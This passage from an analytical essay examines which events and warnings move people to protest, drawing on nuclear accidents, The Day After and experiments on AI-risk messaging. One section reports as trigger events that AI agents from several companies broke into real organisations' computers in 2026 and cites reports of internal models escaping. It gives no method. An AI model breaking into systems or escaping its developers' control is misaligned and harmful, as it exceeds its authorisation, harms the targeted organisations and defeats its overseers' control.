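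The housewives had some experience too. They had been reading social science together every month at a new community centre, and at least one belonged to a women's group that had gathered signatures for the Stockholm Appeal, a 1950 international petition against atomic weapons. Their council, formed in May 1954, included fishmongers, a builders' union, parents' associations and a conservative councillor. It avoided calling itself part of the "peace movement", a label its chairman thought had been tarnished by resistance to the American occupation. Within a month 265,000 people had signed the council's petition, 68 per cent of the ward's population.

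Nishimoto's version is more convincing because it rests on interviews with Sugawara and others who took part. But experienced organisers alone don't explain the result. The Stockholm Appeal had collected only about six million signatures in Japan, some of them with the help of the same people. The end of the occupation in 1952 explains part of the difference, since it made signing safer, but the fear of poisoned fish and radioactive rain probably explains more.

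Mobilisation depended partly on which event people heard about. Fallout contaminated many other tuna boats, but the mainstream movement overlooked their crews, according to *Tuna Fisheries and Thermonuclear Tests, 1954–1963*. The United States had been testing bombs in the Pacific since 1946 without provoking a campaign on this scale. The 1954 tests differed because they put a named crew in a Tokyo hospital and suspect tuna in the shops.

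### Chernobyl in four countries

Three Mile Island and the *Lucky Dragon* are famous partly because protest followed them. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) object in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* that the phrase "suddenly imposed grievances" encourages researchers to study only such cases. They list accidents from the 1950s and 1960s that caused little or no stir at the time, including leaks at Windscale in Britain, the contamination of a huge area of the Urals and the partial meltdown of an American reactor.

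A fairer test is to compare how several countries reacted to the same accident. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. If the accident itself caused protest, neighbouring countries should have reacted similarly. Koopmans and Duyvendak used one national newspaper per country to count anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, Switzerland, France and the Netherlands from 1975 to 1989. They recorded the number of protests in each four-month period and the number of participants per million inhabitants. Where crowd estimates differed, they used the highest so that the exaggeration would be similar in every country.

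| Country | Average radiation dose | State of the nuclear dispute in April 1986 | Protest after Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Medium | Mass campaign against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf | Sharp rise in both protests and participants |
| Switzerland | Medium | Work about to start on a disputed plant at Kaiseraugst | A few mass demonstrations |
| France | Low | Movement marginal since 1981 | Slightly more protests, no real rise in participants |
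| Netherlands | Low | Movement largely inactive since 1981 | No change |

Less than three years after the huge march against missiles in The Hague, only a few dozen Dutch people came to the few rallies held.

Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the differences to what was already happening in each country. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 Germans had demonstrated at Wackersdorf, so the movement had organisers, public attention and a particular building site to oppose. The main opposition party also supported it. In the Netherlands the government was facing an election and quickly postponed its decision on two new nuclear plants, which left protesters without a target. The Swiss government did the same with Kaiseraugst that October, and protest there subsided.

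Governments also influenced whether people thought they were in danger. French officials maintained that the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl had stopped at the border, and no major party contradicted them. The West German government also reassured the public, but states and towns closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables anyway. In Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood chance even without Chernobyl*, the historian Karena Kalmbach traces the creation of Germany's environment ministry to this confusion among the states.

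In polls after Three Mile Island, more than 75 per cent of French respondents thought a similar accident could happen in France and that the authorities would not tell them the truth about it. Even so, 45 per cent favoured continuing the nuclear programme and 37 per cent opposed it, a slightly more favourable result than before the accident, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Few expected to have any influence over the policy.

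Fallout is a simpler explanation, and the table gives it some support, since the two countries with higher doses also had more protest. This proves little, because with only four countries the match would occur one time in six even if dose had no effect. Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that nobody could have known the national averages in the first weeks. Contamination varied greatly within countries, and radiation in parts of France reached up to 400 times the normal level.

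Comparing places within countries is more informative. Crowds demonstrated at the Brokdorf plant in northern Germany, where little fallout had landed, but there were no protests at the two Dutch plants. Germans in Saarbrücken protested against a French plant at Cattenom that went unchallenged in France. At Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities forbade children to play on the grass, while French officials across the bridge said that lettuces much like Kehl's were harmless. But the strongest campaign was at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, which received more fallout than the rest of West Germany. Fallout may well have added to German protest, but it can't explain the demonstrations at Brokdorf.

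The meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011 had similar effects. Large crowds marched in Germany within weeks, when the movement was already fighting a decision from the previous autumn to keep reactors running longer. In Japan, the disaster had less immediate effect than a later decision that people could oppose. The country's largest rally came only in July 2012, soon after the government had allowed two reactors to restart. Protests outside the prime minister's residence then became regular, and *A New Wave Against the Rock* dates the 200th to June 2016.

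### A film instead of an accident

Campaigners can use fiction to show people a disaster that hasn't happened. About 100 million viewers watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States, on 20 November 1983 (Overpeck 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). The broadcast was an unusually large test of whether an imagined disaster can affect the public as a real one would.

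Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys just before and just after the broadcast. They also measured behaviour by checking messages to the White House, Congress, the network, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. They found little change in opinions or behaviour, except that support for President Reagan rose, although many people had expected the film to damage his arms policies.

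Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger changes when they surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. People felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, thought they had less chance of surviving one, and had less wish to survive. But more of them intended to act against nuclear war, especially those who had watched the film. The finding that people felt less able to help conflicts with Fiske's review, which found no change in people's belief in their own influence.

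Surveys taken the same evening catch only first reactions, while surveys weeks apart also pick up the effects of other news, such as the West German parliament's vote, two days after the broadcast, to accept the new American missiles. Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't solve the problem, because many of the changes appeared in both groups, probably through the publicity around the film. The film also came after expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, according to Powell's University of Chicago thesis. People who say they intend to act often don't, as the Dutch petition study showed.

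When *The Day After* aired, there was already a movement that could recruit its viewers. American campaigners had filled Central Park seventeen months earlier, and anti-nuclear groups were ready to take calls, so a lack of organisation can't explain why so little happened. The film gave viewers a reason to be frightened, but by the next day no one had announced a new danger or a decision that they could try to reverse.

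Films may affect the public more when a real accident follows. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, opened less than two weeks before Three Mile Island. *Time* magazine compared the plant's public statements to the script, and the essay on warning shots attributes much of the public's alarm to the film. That claim can't be tested directly, because we can't observe the same accident without the film.

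### The break-ins of 2026

AI had a series of trigger events in the summer of 2026. Within weeks of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had also entered real organisations' computers. If such events mobilise people, there should be more public mobilisation in the months after them than in the months before.

| Measure | Before the break-ins | Afterwards |
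|---|---|---|
| Volunteers signing up to PauseAI each week | About 50 | About 100, with one week of 681 |
| Largest march in London | 300–500 (February) | Up to 1,000 (November) |
| Marches and rallies in San Francisco | 150–200 (March) | Dozens (September), about 150 (November) |
| Americans who think AI is developing too fast | 63% (February), 71% (May) | 64% (October) |

PauseAI sign-ups show the clearest effect. They doubled after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Formosa Deportiva, but the record of 681 came in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which could have brought in volunteers. The 681 sign-ups average about 40 for each of the 17 countries where PauseAI has groups.

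One of Pull the Plug's recruits, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, gave both the break-in and Coxon's warning as reasons for joining. She had never taken direct action before, and in October she helped to disrupt a technology industry dinner in London. A trigger event should draw in newcomers like her, but a few hundred such recruits are too few to make a mass movement.

The marches give less support to the idea that accidents start movements. Even on the highest estimate, London's November march was only 1.4 times the size predicted by PauseAI UK's growth trend before the break-ins. San Francisco had no increase. By contrast, tens of thousands of people marched in Washington six weeks after the Three Mile Island accident.

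Some people outside the usual campaigns did respond. WeMove Europe, which runs petitions on many subjects, launched one that August. *Stop rogue AI tech!* (2026) opens with the Meta incident and asks the European Union for a pause in developing the most dangerous systems. A second version, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), uses the same incident to attack the companies' owners. The two headlines suggest that the organisers were unsure what about the break-in would anger people.

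More than a thousand employees of AI companies also signed a letter that summer arguing for a deliberate pace of development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. That is as many people as joined the largest march about AI, and they came from a far smaller population, though signing a letter is easier than marching.

### Events that people only read about

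Almost everyone learned of the break-ins from the news, whereas many people around Three Mile Island had left their homes and did not need news reports to know that something was wrong. The public cannot see an intrusion into a company's servers or take precautions against it. WeMove Europe concedes in its petition that it "sounds like science fiction".

Distance alone can't explain why an accident fails to mobilise people. Nobody in Germany could see or feel the radiation from Chernobyl, and Tokyo's shoppers were thousands of kilometres from the nuclear test at Bikini. But in both cases the danger reached ordinary things such as lettuces, playgrounds and fish, and the authorities gave instructions about them. Parents who had to keep a child indoors were unlikely to see the accident as just foreign news.

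Reported events also leave more room for argument about what happened. The French government could deny a danger that its citizens could not measure. In the AI cases, the companies themselves disclosed the incidents, and a reader may take a disclosure as proof either that the systems are out of control or that the company is monitoring them. At Three Mile Island, the plant's spokesmen soon had to withdraw their reassurances, which increased public distrust. If outsiders had uncovered the AI break-ins after months of denials, the reaction might have been stronger.

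### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people who work on AI safety hope for a "warning shot", an incident in which AI visibly does serious but not catastrophic damage and persuades the public to demand action. The essay on Three Mile Island argues that governments are unlikely to do much without one. For this to work, the accident must come before any catastrophe, people must see it as evidence of a larger danger rather than a fault the company has fixed, and their alarm must last until someone makes use of it.

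The record supports the idea that accidents change opinion quickly, even when people don't understand the technology. After Three Mile Island, 36 per cent of respondents in a *New York Times* poll believed the accident would produce a mushroom cloud. But support for nuclear power briefly recovered within months, then fell again partly because an official report revived the coverage. The essay therefore advises finding allies and working out specific policies before an accident happens, though it acknowledges that a single accident is weak evidence.

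*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* similarly argues that a movement must already have the capacity to use a sudden opportunity when it comes. PauseAI was asking for money at the time, so it had an interest in making this argument. Still, West Germany in 1986 fits it well. Three Mile Island and Suginami fit only in part, because new groups formed there within weeks, though experienced campaigners helped them.

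The break-ins of 2026 may have been too small to count against the warning-shot idea, since they did no harm that most people could see. But a larger incident would not necessarily be enough to start a movement. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet it drew much more notice than some earlier American nuclear accidents that did kill people.

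## Which warnings about AI make people willing to act?

Campaigners can choose which dangers to talk about. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race mostly warn that AI could escape control and kill everyone, while Pull the Plug talks mainly about harm that AI is already doing. If the proximate harm account is right, warnings about a lost job or an injured child should move more people to act than warnings about human extinction.

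Since 2024, several research teams have run experiments to test which warnings about AI make people willing to act. In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign the text each person reads, so if one large group ends up more willing to act than another, the text is probably the reason. They usually measure what people say they would do. A few studies also offer a real petition, and far fewer people sign it than say they will.

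### Environment first, extinction last

In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a trial that tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults, including arguments about environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The lab preregistered the trial, recording its plans beforehand, which left it less room to pick a flattering result.

In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the lab reports that environmental arguments increased people's willingness to act the most and extinction arguments the least. An essay by the founder of a technology company, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives four of the scores on the lab's index: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real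 petition for AI regulation.

An index can make small differences look large, so the gap between scores of 14 and 100 may be small in practice. Suppose the index expresses each argument's effect as a percentage of the strongest one's, and that 24 per cent of people would sign a petition without reading any argument. If the environmental argument raised that to 30 per cent, the scores would imply 27.5 per cent for the jobs argument and 24.8 per cent for the extinction argument. If it raised signing to 54 per cent, the same scores would imply 41 and 28 per cent. A campaign could ignore the gaps of a few points in the first case, but not the gaps of ten or twenty in the second.

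The trial's size also limits how precisely it can rank the arguments. If each person read only one argument, about 315 people read each. When about a quarter of people sign, two groups of that size can easily differ by seven percentage points by chance. The gap between the top and bottom arguments is the most likely to be real, but chance probably widened it, because the top argument of 11 is likely to have had some good luck and the bottom one some bad luck.

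News can also change the ranking. During the trial, users were creating sexualised images of real people with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The essay reports that anger about children's safety surged in participants' written answers the week the scandal peaked.

The subject that worried people most was not the one that made them most willing to act. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the lab found that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern. The network concludes that warfare is therefore the subject most likely to prompt protest, but that doesn't follow if worry and willingness to act differ in this way.

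The lab has close ties to climate campaigning. Its founder, James Özden, worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and the funders listed in its proposal on Manifund include the Climate Emergency Fund. Preregistration makes it less likely that these ties influenced the analysis, though the lab still chose and wrote the 11 texts. In a separate online experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulating AI and reduced support for subsidising it. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference. But the experiment measured opinions about policy, which are easier to change than behaviour.

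### Choosing between eighteen messages

In an American test, a different warning came first but the same one came last. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 people which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time.

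Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose produces a clear ranking, because nobody can call every message very persuasive. But people had to pick a winner and a loser even if all four messages moved them or none did. Extinction's last place therefore shows only that it did worse than the other themes. Because there was no comparison group that read no message, the ranking doesn't show that the extinction warning had no effect or put anyone off.

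Because each theme had three messages, one badly chosen message can also change a theme's ranking. The mental health theme did poorly largely because people disliked one message, about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real. The theme's other two messages averaged a neutral score. The researchers concluded that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but they could test only a tiny share of the ways to warn about extinction.

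All four authors work for organisations with an interest in the paper's findings. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI risks. Their co-authors work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper set out to find which messages could build public pressure, so it is closer to market research than to a neutral test of a theory.

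### Saying yes and signing

The largest experiment on warnings about jobs took place just before the American election of 2024. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The Italian province of Bolzano paid for the research, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin funds one author's salary.

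A control group read nothing, and the other participants each read one of three statements by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one described the future as uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue.

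They then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which took the same three positions. The table gives each statement's effect in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
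| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any of the petitions | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to a campaigner's warning, made more people want politicians to act but didn't make people more willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, but in their results only the optimistic and balanced statements had this effect, and the reduction came from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. So a campaigner who warns about jobs would have no reason to fear losing signers.

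About 43 per cent of all participants (roughly 4,900 people) said they would sign a petition, and about 3 per cent (roughly 340) did, or one for every fourteen who said they would. By comparison, about 70 per cent of the Dutch people who at first intended to sign the petition against cruise missiles did so.

Some of the difference comes from the way the survey worked. The polling company did not let the researchers offer the link as soon as people chose a petition, so it appeared on the last screen, and people had to go to another website to sign. The researchers could count signatures but not match them to the statements people had read, so the table's last row covers intentions only. The Dutch petition was also part of a national campaign, whereas people finishing a paid survey alone at a computer have nobody nearby who is signing too.

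If the whole US population behaved like the sample, the 3 per cent would equal 6.8 million signatures, according to the researchers. But participants were paid to read about the petition and then shown the link, which a campaign can't do for every American.

The effects also faded. The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference in the policies they favoured. Half said they had become politically active on the subject or would do so in future, but for most this meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

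### Why jobs do well in one test and badly in another

The American and British rankings seem to contradict each other about jobs, but the tests used different lists of arguments.

| Warning | Social Change Lab, Britain | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 (highest) | Not tested |
| Job losses | 58 | Highest |
| Harm to children | No warning about children and AI companions | Second |
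| Harm to relationships | 38 | Not tested as a theme |
| Extinction | 14 (lowest) | Lowest |

Warnings about job losses came first in a test that didn't include the environment, and well behind warnings about the environment in one that did. Job losses and extinction were the two warnings included in both tests, and job losses moved more people each time. Both results could hold in both countries.

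Americans may also worry more about work than Britons do. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and the cost of living made job losses seem an especially immediate threat to Americans in October 2025. In European polls they cite, most people viewed AI at work favourably, and they suggest stronger labour protections may partly explain the difference.

A trial also measures what a text adds to what people already think. Social Change Lab reports that job losses are the harm people most often mention without prompting. Many readers may therefore learn little from another warning about jobs, while a text about water and electricity may tell them something new. Familiar worries would then score low in a trial, even if they motivate much of the action people take. This is a guess, but it would explain why the lab's ranking differs so much from the order in which people bring up their worries.

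Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of a threat to their own job as a political matter, and they saw retraining as their own responsibility. In framing theory's terms, they knew what was wrong but did not blame anyone or see a remedy that needed other people. This fits Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which forecasts of job losses raised worry about unemployment without raising support for any government remedy.

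Outside experiments, workers do act on fears about AI when a union gives them the means. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in early 2026, partly over AI, and won AI safeguards in their contracts. Survey experiments don't give participants a union to act through, so they may underestimate how well warnings about jobs mobilise people.

### Why extinction comes last

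Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail, but concede they have no direct evidence that any of these operates when people hear about AI.

According to terror management theory, which American psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and pushing the reminder away. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore attract attention but lead most people to dismiss it. The supporting research is on subjects other than AI, such as conversations with cancer patients and the effects of advertising.

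The evidence for the theory is weaker than the paper suggests. In Many Labs 4, Richard Klein and colleagues had around twenty laboratories repeat one of the theory's classic experiments. They could not reproduce the effect, though supporters of the theory dispute their analysis. Trippenbach and colleagues' own findings also fit the theory poorly. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Stories about a child's death also remind people of death, yet they drew people in. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did better than messages about extinction.

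Nuclear protest is an even bigger problem for the theory, because campaigners warned of mass death and millions marched. Trippenbach and colleagues reply in a footnote that nuclear war was a special case, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That may be true of older protesters, but the young people who took part in the 1980s had no such memories. In making this reply, they also give up the claim that reminders of death drive people away, since they accept that people can face a deadly danger they can easily picture.

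The second reason is exponential growth bias, which may make forecasts of runaway AI progress seem unrealistic. But forecasts of mass unemployment depend on the same rapid progress, and messages about jobs did best.

Their remaining reason is the self-reference effect: people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people have no experience to connect with warnings about one. But remembering a warning doesn't necessarily lead to acting on it, and several findings suggest that people don't need a personal stake. Messages about children were the second choice even among people without children. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, one of the groups readiest to take civic action was better off than average and worried more about society than about its own jobs. The pessimistic statement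 in Battiston and colleagues' experiment raised demand for government action without making people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs.

These results fit better with the idea that people need to picture a victim, who can be somebody else. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which the most compelling story about AI risk concerned an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story described a fictional future, while the others came from news reports. A nerve agent attack would be far less severe than extinction, but the result suggests that campaigners could describe catastrophic risks more effectively than the tested messages did.

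The essay against leading with extinction makes a related argument, which it wrongly attributes to Trippenbach and colleagues. The argument is that stories that move people to act have someone to rescue, and if everyone dies there is no survivor to root for and nothing for the reader to do.

People may also not believe the warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an American survey, 59 per cent agreed with it and 26 per cent did not. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that, among dissenters asked for their reasons, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many said that other threats were more urgent. Another 8.8 per cent thought humans would keep AI under control, and 5 per cent thought it couldn't cause harm.

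Such answers can't settle the matter, because someone who was avoiding the thought of death would probably also say that extinction was unlikely. But disbelief is consistent with the low estimates of the chance of extinction that Coleman and colleagues found. It also explains extinction's last place without any theory about fear of death, because people don't march against things they think won't happen.

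Better explanations of AI might even make this harder for campaigners. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies public communication, advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The institute also tested several definitions of AI. The most effective ones led people to understand AI as a system that detects patterns in data and to think of it less as conscious. An AI doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous, but some of the dissenters in the earlier survey gave its lack of sentience as a reason to doubt that it could do harm.

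### Persuading people and getting them to sign

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with studies that measure only opinion. Its two studies involved 14,779 British adults. Chatbots using different methods of persuasion talked to participants about one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare, while a control group talked to a chatbot about something neutral. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Four of the five authors list the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, among their employers.

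A chatbot conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in one study and 0.18 across the eight in the other (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A moderate link is still possible, because with so few versions, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily have produced figures this low.

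In the study of eight strategies, the one that relied on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. This is the clearest sign that persuading people differs from getting them to act. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

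The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and made signing more likely mainly among those who already supported it. This matches Klandermans's distinction between winning people over to a cause (consensus mobilisation) and getting supporters to act (action mobilisation). If most people already dislike the way AI is developing, a campaign may gain more by asking them to do something specific than by giving them more reasons to worry.

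Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of persuading people about each petition. They did not test warnings about AI or compare one danger with another, so a danger that causes more worry may still prompt more action. Their result does mean that researchers should count signatures as well as ask about concern. Even so, signing takes a few minutes, and the participants were taking a paid survey, so they were more attentive than someone scrolling past a post.

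Joining a movement takes longer than any of these experiments lasted. Participants read a text once, usually alone, and answer within minutes. Someone who joins a campaign typically hears the message many times, hears the other side reply, talks about it with friends, and is invited by somebody they know. The sympathisers who marched in The Hague needed other people to go with, and an experiment that leaves out friends can't measure how much a warning would achieve with their help. Social Change Lab acknowledged in its funding proposal that messages which work in controlled settings might not lead to real mobilisation. It planned to check its results against interviews with campaigners and the history of earlier movements.

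### Should campaigns lead with extinction?

The essay argues that campaigners should open with environmental costs, children and livelihoods rather than extinction, because people drawn in by these concerns may later come to understand the larger risks. It doesn't deny the danger of extinction. The experiments give this advice some support, but two poor comparisons weaken the essay's case.

One account reports that the Seismic Foundation found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, cite the same survey as evidence that concern had held steady at around 60 per cent. The disagreement probably comes from comparing answers to different questions, which has also confused earlier claims about fear of AI.

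The essay also contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's London march in February 2026 with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, but signing is much easier than marching. More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, although they came from a far larger population than the town's.

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harm that AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its present harms or praised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present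 harms such as bias, which remained their greater worry. These results count against the critics' claim, but the experiments measured concern after a single exposure, so they can't show whether the two subjects compete for newspaper space or campaign money over several years.

Defenders of extinction warnings can also cite behaviour outside experiments. PauseAI had its record week for volunteer sign-ups when Coxon warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The drama of the resignation and PauseAI's own protests may explain part of the rise, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that such warnings repel everyone.

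Politicians may respond differently from the general public. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports that ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, says it has won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties. The essay accepts that such persuasion is valuable and argues only that it won't create public pressure.

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people who believe in the danger from AI should say so plainly. He thinks listeners take the danger more seriously when a speaker states it with conviction than when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. The message tests didn't measure this, because their readers saw short anonymous texts.

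Averages can also hide the few people who matter most to a small movement. Suppose 1,000 people read each of two leaflets. The one about the environment produces 100 extra signatures and no volunteers, while the one about extinction produces 14 extra signatures and five people who volunteer every weekend. Judged by signatures, the environmental leaflet is about seven times as effective, but an organiser with no volunteers might prefer the other. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who already work on AI safety took up the cause because of warnings of mortal danger, and are probably unusual in responding to them. Such warnings may therefore help to recruit organisers, but this doesn't show that they would draw large crowds.

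The deepest disagreement is about what newcomers would be joining. Someone who signs a petition about a data centre's water use hasn't agreed that companies should stop training more capable models. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that measures politicians might introduce after a child's death, such as safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, could also restrain more dangerous systems. They compare this to how air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental cause. But they concede that a campaign about chatbots and children may lead only to parental controls, and they call the expected overlap the least proven claim in their essay.

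People will support some AI safeguards without a warning of extinction. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), American respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, a duty to report dangerous incidents and a switch for turning off AI in a crisis. They did not include a pause, which most people would probably need a much stronger reason to support.

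Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, told Transformer at the London march in February that campaigners could talk about how AI is affecting people now as well as "less likely but very serious scenarios", without setting one against the other. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments suggest that people can worry about both.

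## Is it fear, anger or hope that makes people act?

The same warning about AI can frighten one reader and anger another, so ranking warnings doesn't explain why some people act. According to the emotion and efficacy account, worried people act only if they also feel anger or hope and believe that acting works. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea in hundreds of studies of protest and more recently in very large experiments about climate change.

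### Identity, injustice and efficacy

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) sets out the best-known psychological model of protest, which has three parts. Identity is the sense of belonging to a group, such as nurses, women or the peace movement. Injustice is the sense that others are treating the group unfairly. Efficacy is the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together. Identity leads to protest both directly and by strengthening the other two motives. A nurse who feels strongly attached to her profession is more likely to join its protests for that reason alone. She is also more likely to resent a cut in nurses' pay and to believe that nurses can reverse it.

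The three psychologists tested the model with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. In *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage*, Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) ran another meta-analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people. They added a fourth motive, moral conviction, the belief that an issue is a matter of right and wrong.

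The table shows how closely each motive is associated with protest. The overall figures for 2021 appear in a review by da Costa, Páez and colleagues (2023), *Social movements and collective behavior*. Many of the studies counted people who approved of a protest or meant to join one, so the last two columns separate these people from those who had acted.

| Motive | Correlation, 2008 | Correlation, 2021 | Attitudes and intentions only, 2021 | Behaviour only, 2021 |
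|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Moral conviction | Not tested | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

If half of a town identifies with a movement and half of the town protests, a correlation of 0.40 means that 70 per cent of those who identify with the movement protest, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. With a correlation of 0.24, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent. Each motive makes a real difference, but studies of intentions exaggerate it for every motive except moral conviction, and only ten results on moral conviction concerned behaviour. Together, the four motives account for about 27 per cent of the variation between people.

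The 2008 analysis also found that protest was more strongly correlated with feeling an injustice than with noticing one. The correlation was 0.49 for anger, resentment and similar feelings, and 0.34 for simply judging that a group was getting less than it deserved. Van Zomeren and colleagues explain that anger gives people an urge to confront whoever is responsible.

### Why correlations don't settle the cause

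Anger may lead someone to join a march, but marching can also make people angry, because they hear speeches, meet others with the same complaint and perhaps quarrel with the police. Something else may also cause both. Someone from a political family, for example, may be quicker to take offence at injustice and may also have parents who take her to demonstrations.

Van Zomeren and colleagues tried to address this problem by looking separately at studies that had either changed people's motives in an experiment or measured them before the protest. In these studies, the correlations for injustice and efficacy were almost the same as in the others. The correlation for identity was 0.30, against 0.41 in the others, though the gap could be due to chance. They took these results as good evidence that the motives cause protest.

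That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Measuring a motive before a protest rules out the protest as its cause, but a political family could still explain both the motive and the protest. In the 2021 analysis, only nine of the 259 results on injustice and seven of the 216 on efficacy came from studies that could establish cause. The safest reading is that people who protest are usually angry, attached to a group and fairly confident in it, and that making other people feel the same way would probably lead some of them to protest.

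In nearly every study, people who are more confident that a group will succeed are also more likely to take part. This is puzzling because, on Olson's argument about free riding, someone who expects the group to succeed has a good reason to let it do so without her. If people generally reasoned this way, the correlation would be negative. Perhaps it is positive because people don't want to miss a victory or to let down others who are trying.

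### When fear works

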